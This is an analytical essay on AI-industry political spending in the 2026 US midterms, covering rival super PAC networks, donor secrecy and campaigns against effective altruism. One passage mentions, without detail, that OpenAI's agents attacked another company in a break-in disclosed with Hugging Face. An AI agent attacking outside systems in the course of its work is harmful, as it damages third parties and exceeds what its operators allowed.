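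After that, both networks became more cautious. They had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but only 5 per cent of AI groups' direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race in November was in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Together with an affiliate that promotes data centres, it spent $4.8 million backing her. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 per cent to 46.7.

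Public First's results were mixed too. Its Republican candidates lost in Alabama, where it had spent $960,000, and in Florida, where it had spent $857,000 on the nominee. It was on the winning side in Colorado, where it opposed a Republican incumbent, and in Nebraska, where it supported one. Either network could easily look successful, because most of the seats were safe. Molly White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calls this a "back the winners" strategy. The cryptocurrency network she analysed boasted of winning about 92 per cent of its races. It had won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

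*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes Public First calling the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". This gives Public First's own spending too much credit. Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, on a night when Democrats won control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of the Democrats' success to anger about data centres. Party affiliation and local grievances explain the results at least as well as AI advertising does. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

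Campaign money may have influence even when it fails to win elections. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency network's power in Congress came from members' fear of it. A count of wins and losses would miss a legislator who quietly dropped a bill to avoid an $8 million campaign against her. Fear of such spending could also deter legislators from opposing safety rules.

Some of the spending fits neither camp's stereotype. Public First spent $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who had signed the December 2023 House letter criticising AI safety research. It may not have known about the letter or may not have minded, but the spending suggests that the network does not punish every critic.

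### AI companies on both sides

*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a study by the Campaign Legal Center, a campaign-finance watchdog, reports that as of late September, AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and to nonprofits that need not name their donors. It places Anthropic with OpenAI, Andreessen and Horowitz in a small group that expects to profit from AI and wants to choose its rules, rather than dividing the money into two sides.

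Anthropic gave Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First network, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic says the gifts support public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". It argues that governments should be able to block dangerous models and penalise companies that break safety rules, powers that would also apply to Anthropic. Critics could respond that large companies can comply with such rules more easily than small ones, as Deborah Raji argued about licensing in 2023.

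The restriction on Anthropic's gifts limits election spending less than it seems to. Suppose a nonprofit has $20 million from other donors and plans to spend half on education and half on elections. If a company gives it $10 million for education only, the nonprofit can move its own education money to elections without shrinking its education work. Tax law adds to the effect because a social welfare nonprofit may spend on elections only if that isn't its main activity, so spending more on education allows it to spend more on candidates.

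Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that the OpenAI employees who donated the most gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups supporting him, while the company's president was paying for the campaign against him. Anthropic's employees gave in line with their chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million himself. Three of his staff gave $400,000 or more each.

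These gifts make it harder to describe Public First's funding as either longtermist or industry money. Many of the named donors belong to the effective altruist or AI safety communities, and many of them also own shares in an AI company. The Campaign Legal Center's grouping is accurate about where the money comes from, but it is less useful to a legislator deciding how to vote, because the two networks want opposite things from her.

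### Disclosure by both networks

The safety side is worse at naming its donors. Early in the campaign, Transformer's editorial *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticized Public First Action for passing at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to super PACs. The nonprofit had disclosed only one donor, Anthropic, whose money could not be used for elections, so the $5.5 million had to come from others.

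The sum has since grown. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that Jobs and Democracy, Public First's Democratic arm, had raised $20.7 million by the end of September. About three-quarters of that, $15.4 million, came directly from Public First Action. By the same reasoning, people whom voters can't identify paid for most of the campaign to elect Bores. Public First Action declined to comment on its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 under his own name, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

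Keeping donors secret is standard, but Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. A group that asks companies to publish their safety tests for outsiders to check has a weak case for hiding who paid to elect the legislators who would make that law. Donors may fear retaliation from employers or the White House, which is a better reason for secrecy, though Cohen and the Anthropic employees accepted that risk.

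Leading the Future names the donors to its super PACs, so a voter could learn that Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans had paid for the attacks on Bores. But it also funds a nonprofit, Build American AI, that keeps its other donors secret. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), The Intercept found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. OpenAI says it is staying out of the elections, and its president describes his $25 million as personal.

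Transformer's criticism of Public First Action is more credible because it went against the interests of Transformer's own supporters. The Tarbell Center, which gets most of its money from Coefficient, publishes Transformer. That funding is a reason to read Transformer's reports on Leading the Future's failures with some care. But its criticism of Public First Action counts against the idea that the money keeps recipients from criticising safety groups.

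### How the criticism changed hands

In 2023, critics of longtermist influence were mostly AI-ethics scholars such as Raji, who wanted more regulation of AI's present harms. In 2024 letters, Ted Cruz used some of the same reporting to argue that longtermist donors had produced too much regulation.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, went much further in November 2025. According to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by Bankman-Fried, Dustin Moskovitz and others. He relied on the research of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that worry about extinction from AI. She traced more than $1 billion to a few donors and named Open Philanthropy as "by far" the largest.

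Sacks is right that a few donors supply most of the money, and a total above $1 billion is believable, since Coefficient's AI fund alone gave nearly a third of that in 2025. But he presented Weiss-Blatt's figure as the cost of a publicity campaign, when it covers efforts to study or reduce the risk, including laboratory research that the public never sees.

As evidence that the campaign had worked, he cited a poll in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 per cent of Americans. The figures match an international survey in Stanford's *AI Index* for 2025, in which 40 per cent of Canadians and 36 per cent of Dutch respondents agreed. The Netherlands has seen very little longtermist money, so something other than the donors must explain much of the gap between rich Western countries and China.

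Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg a different reason for doubt. He said most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the fears the billionaires talked about. This was a good point in 2025 but a weaker one by September 2026, when Politico's poll found that most Americans also saw a real risk of extinction.

An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that AI had enormous potential and unprecedented risks, and that the funder supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. Adelstein also objected to the argument's logic, saying that rich people agreeing that a risk is serious is no evidence that it isn't.

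The Pentagon's criticism of effective altruism had even less to do with grants. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain after the company refused to drop limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. He accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism. In mid-September a Department of War account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian".

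These remarks don't allege that any donor paid for any decision, so readers can check little in them. Anthropic's founders have well-documented ties to effective altruism, but the company's limits on military use concerned surveillance and weapons, which worry many people who have never heard of the movement.

Forlini reports that critics considered the September attacks a way to discredit wider concern about AI before it turned into legislation. The timing supports them, since leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic had just given loud warnings and Trump had quickly rejected an international slowdown. The motive doesn't settle whether the donors have too much influence, because an official who wants to protect AI companies can still cite a true figure about Open Philanthropy. Motive is a better guide to what a critic leaves out. Sacks, for instance, objected to billionaires shaping AI policy two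 months after Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman began funding Leading the Future.

### Claims of a coordinated campaign

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a post that the AI companies were gambling with people's lives. More than 100 million people read the post within a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

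Ben Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argued that the press had misunderstood the story. He wrote that Coxon had belonged to a network of effective altruists before joining either company and had not been frightened by his own work. The network, he said, helped Coxon choose his timing and spread the message. Goertzel, who leads a rival effort to build general AI, nevertheless thought Coxon's fears were "heartfelt".

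If Coxon held these views for years, reporters who described a sudden conversion were wrong, but his long-standing worry is not evidence that anyone scheduled his resignation. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thought that Coxon was "totally unaware of what was going to come". Earlier resignations over safety had drawn much less attention, and Lambert attributes the difference to the Hugging Face break-in and AI's recent breakthroughs in mathematics. His account explains the size of the reaction without assuming a plan, though friends may well have helped Coxon with the post.

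Justin Wang (2026) made the broadest charge in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* described a "premeditated effort" to win support for a government slowdown of AI. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Two days later Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of AI companies released *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development.

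Gathering 1,300 signatures certainly took some coordination, and the letter credited two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, with organisational support. Wang traced both to effective altruism through old jobs, forum accounts, political donations and Encode's published list of funders, so much of the network he describes as hidden was already public.

His evidence for premeditation is weaker. Campaigners can half-write a letter and wait for an event that makes people listen, as advocates of other causes do, but they could not have arranged for OpenAI's agents to attack another company. Some of the links are also very loose. Wang notes that Page Hedley of Guidelight had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, but Hedley worked there in 2024 and 2025, after FTX had collapsed.

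The political links have a similar problem, because they point to both sides. Wang reports that Lieu had accepted donations from Anthropic, which ranked second among his contributors. Companies may not give directly to candidates for Congress, so such rankings add up gifts from employees and company political committees. Lieu's Republican partner on the bill, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, received $200,000 in support from Leading the Future, according to Hashim and Irwin. If the Anthropic donations show that effective altruists were behind the Kill Switch Act, the support for Moran would show that their main opponents were behind it too.

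Emails, drafts or payments dated before the break-in or the resignation would be much better evidence of a plan, but none seem to have become public.

### Who pays the critics

Critics who ask where AI safety groups get their money can expect the same question. Peter Thiel, now a prominent investor in AI and defence technology, co-founded the Stanford Review in 1987. This doesn't show that he had any part in Wang's article, just as Hedley's old job doesn't show that Longview planned the open letter. But a reader who finds Hedley's old job suspicious has as much reason to be suspicious of Thiel's role in founding the Review.

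The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes evaluators, donors, subsidised journalists and regulators as a system in which each group strengthens the others. The foundation, which campaigns against online censorship, is right that investors in AI companies also support organisations that assess those companies. But it also objects to METR because its head has argued for open borders, which has no bearing on whether METR's tests are sound. It complains that RAND gets more than half its money from the federal government, although this makes RAND less dependent on Open Philanthropy. The foundation's own donation link goes through another body, the Institute for Citizen-Focused Service, so finding out who paid for the article starts with finding out who supports that institute.

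By the standard in its own article, the foundation should name its large donors and their share of its budget, and so should Public First Action and Build American AI. Sacks was a well-known venture capitalist, so his interests were easier to see, but a sentence about his firm's investments would still have helped readers of a post about "propaganda money". The AI-ethics groups have received large grants from the Ford Foundation and other funders, whose published databases are about as informative as Good Ventures'.

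### The effect of the attacks

The attacks may have helped the movement they were meant to discredit. Forlini reports that public hostility to AI seemed to grow after the administration's September campaign, and asks whether officials had given effective altruism "the biggest platform it's ever had". Few voters had any opinion of the movement before a government department denounced it by name. But the campaign followed Coxon's resignation and the summer's incidents so closely that nobody can tell how much of any increase in hostility it caused. The publicity could also hurt the movement, because Republicans who first hear of effective altruism as an enemy of the military may become harder to persuade about pandemics as well as AI.

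No congressional committee seems to have held a hearing on longtermist funding in 2026, and no agency seems to have changed its rules on outside-funded advisers because of the charges. The Pentagon's action against Anthropic came closest, but it concerned a supplier's contract terms, not donors, fellowships or think tanks. Officials have meanwhile adopted some of what the safety groups wanted. In October the government's new Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It also assigned Emil Michael, who had called effective altruism dangerous a month earlier, to set up a system for reporting AI incidents.
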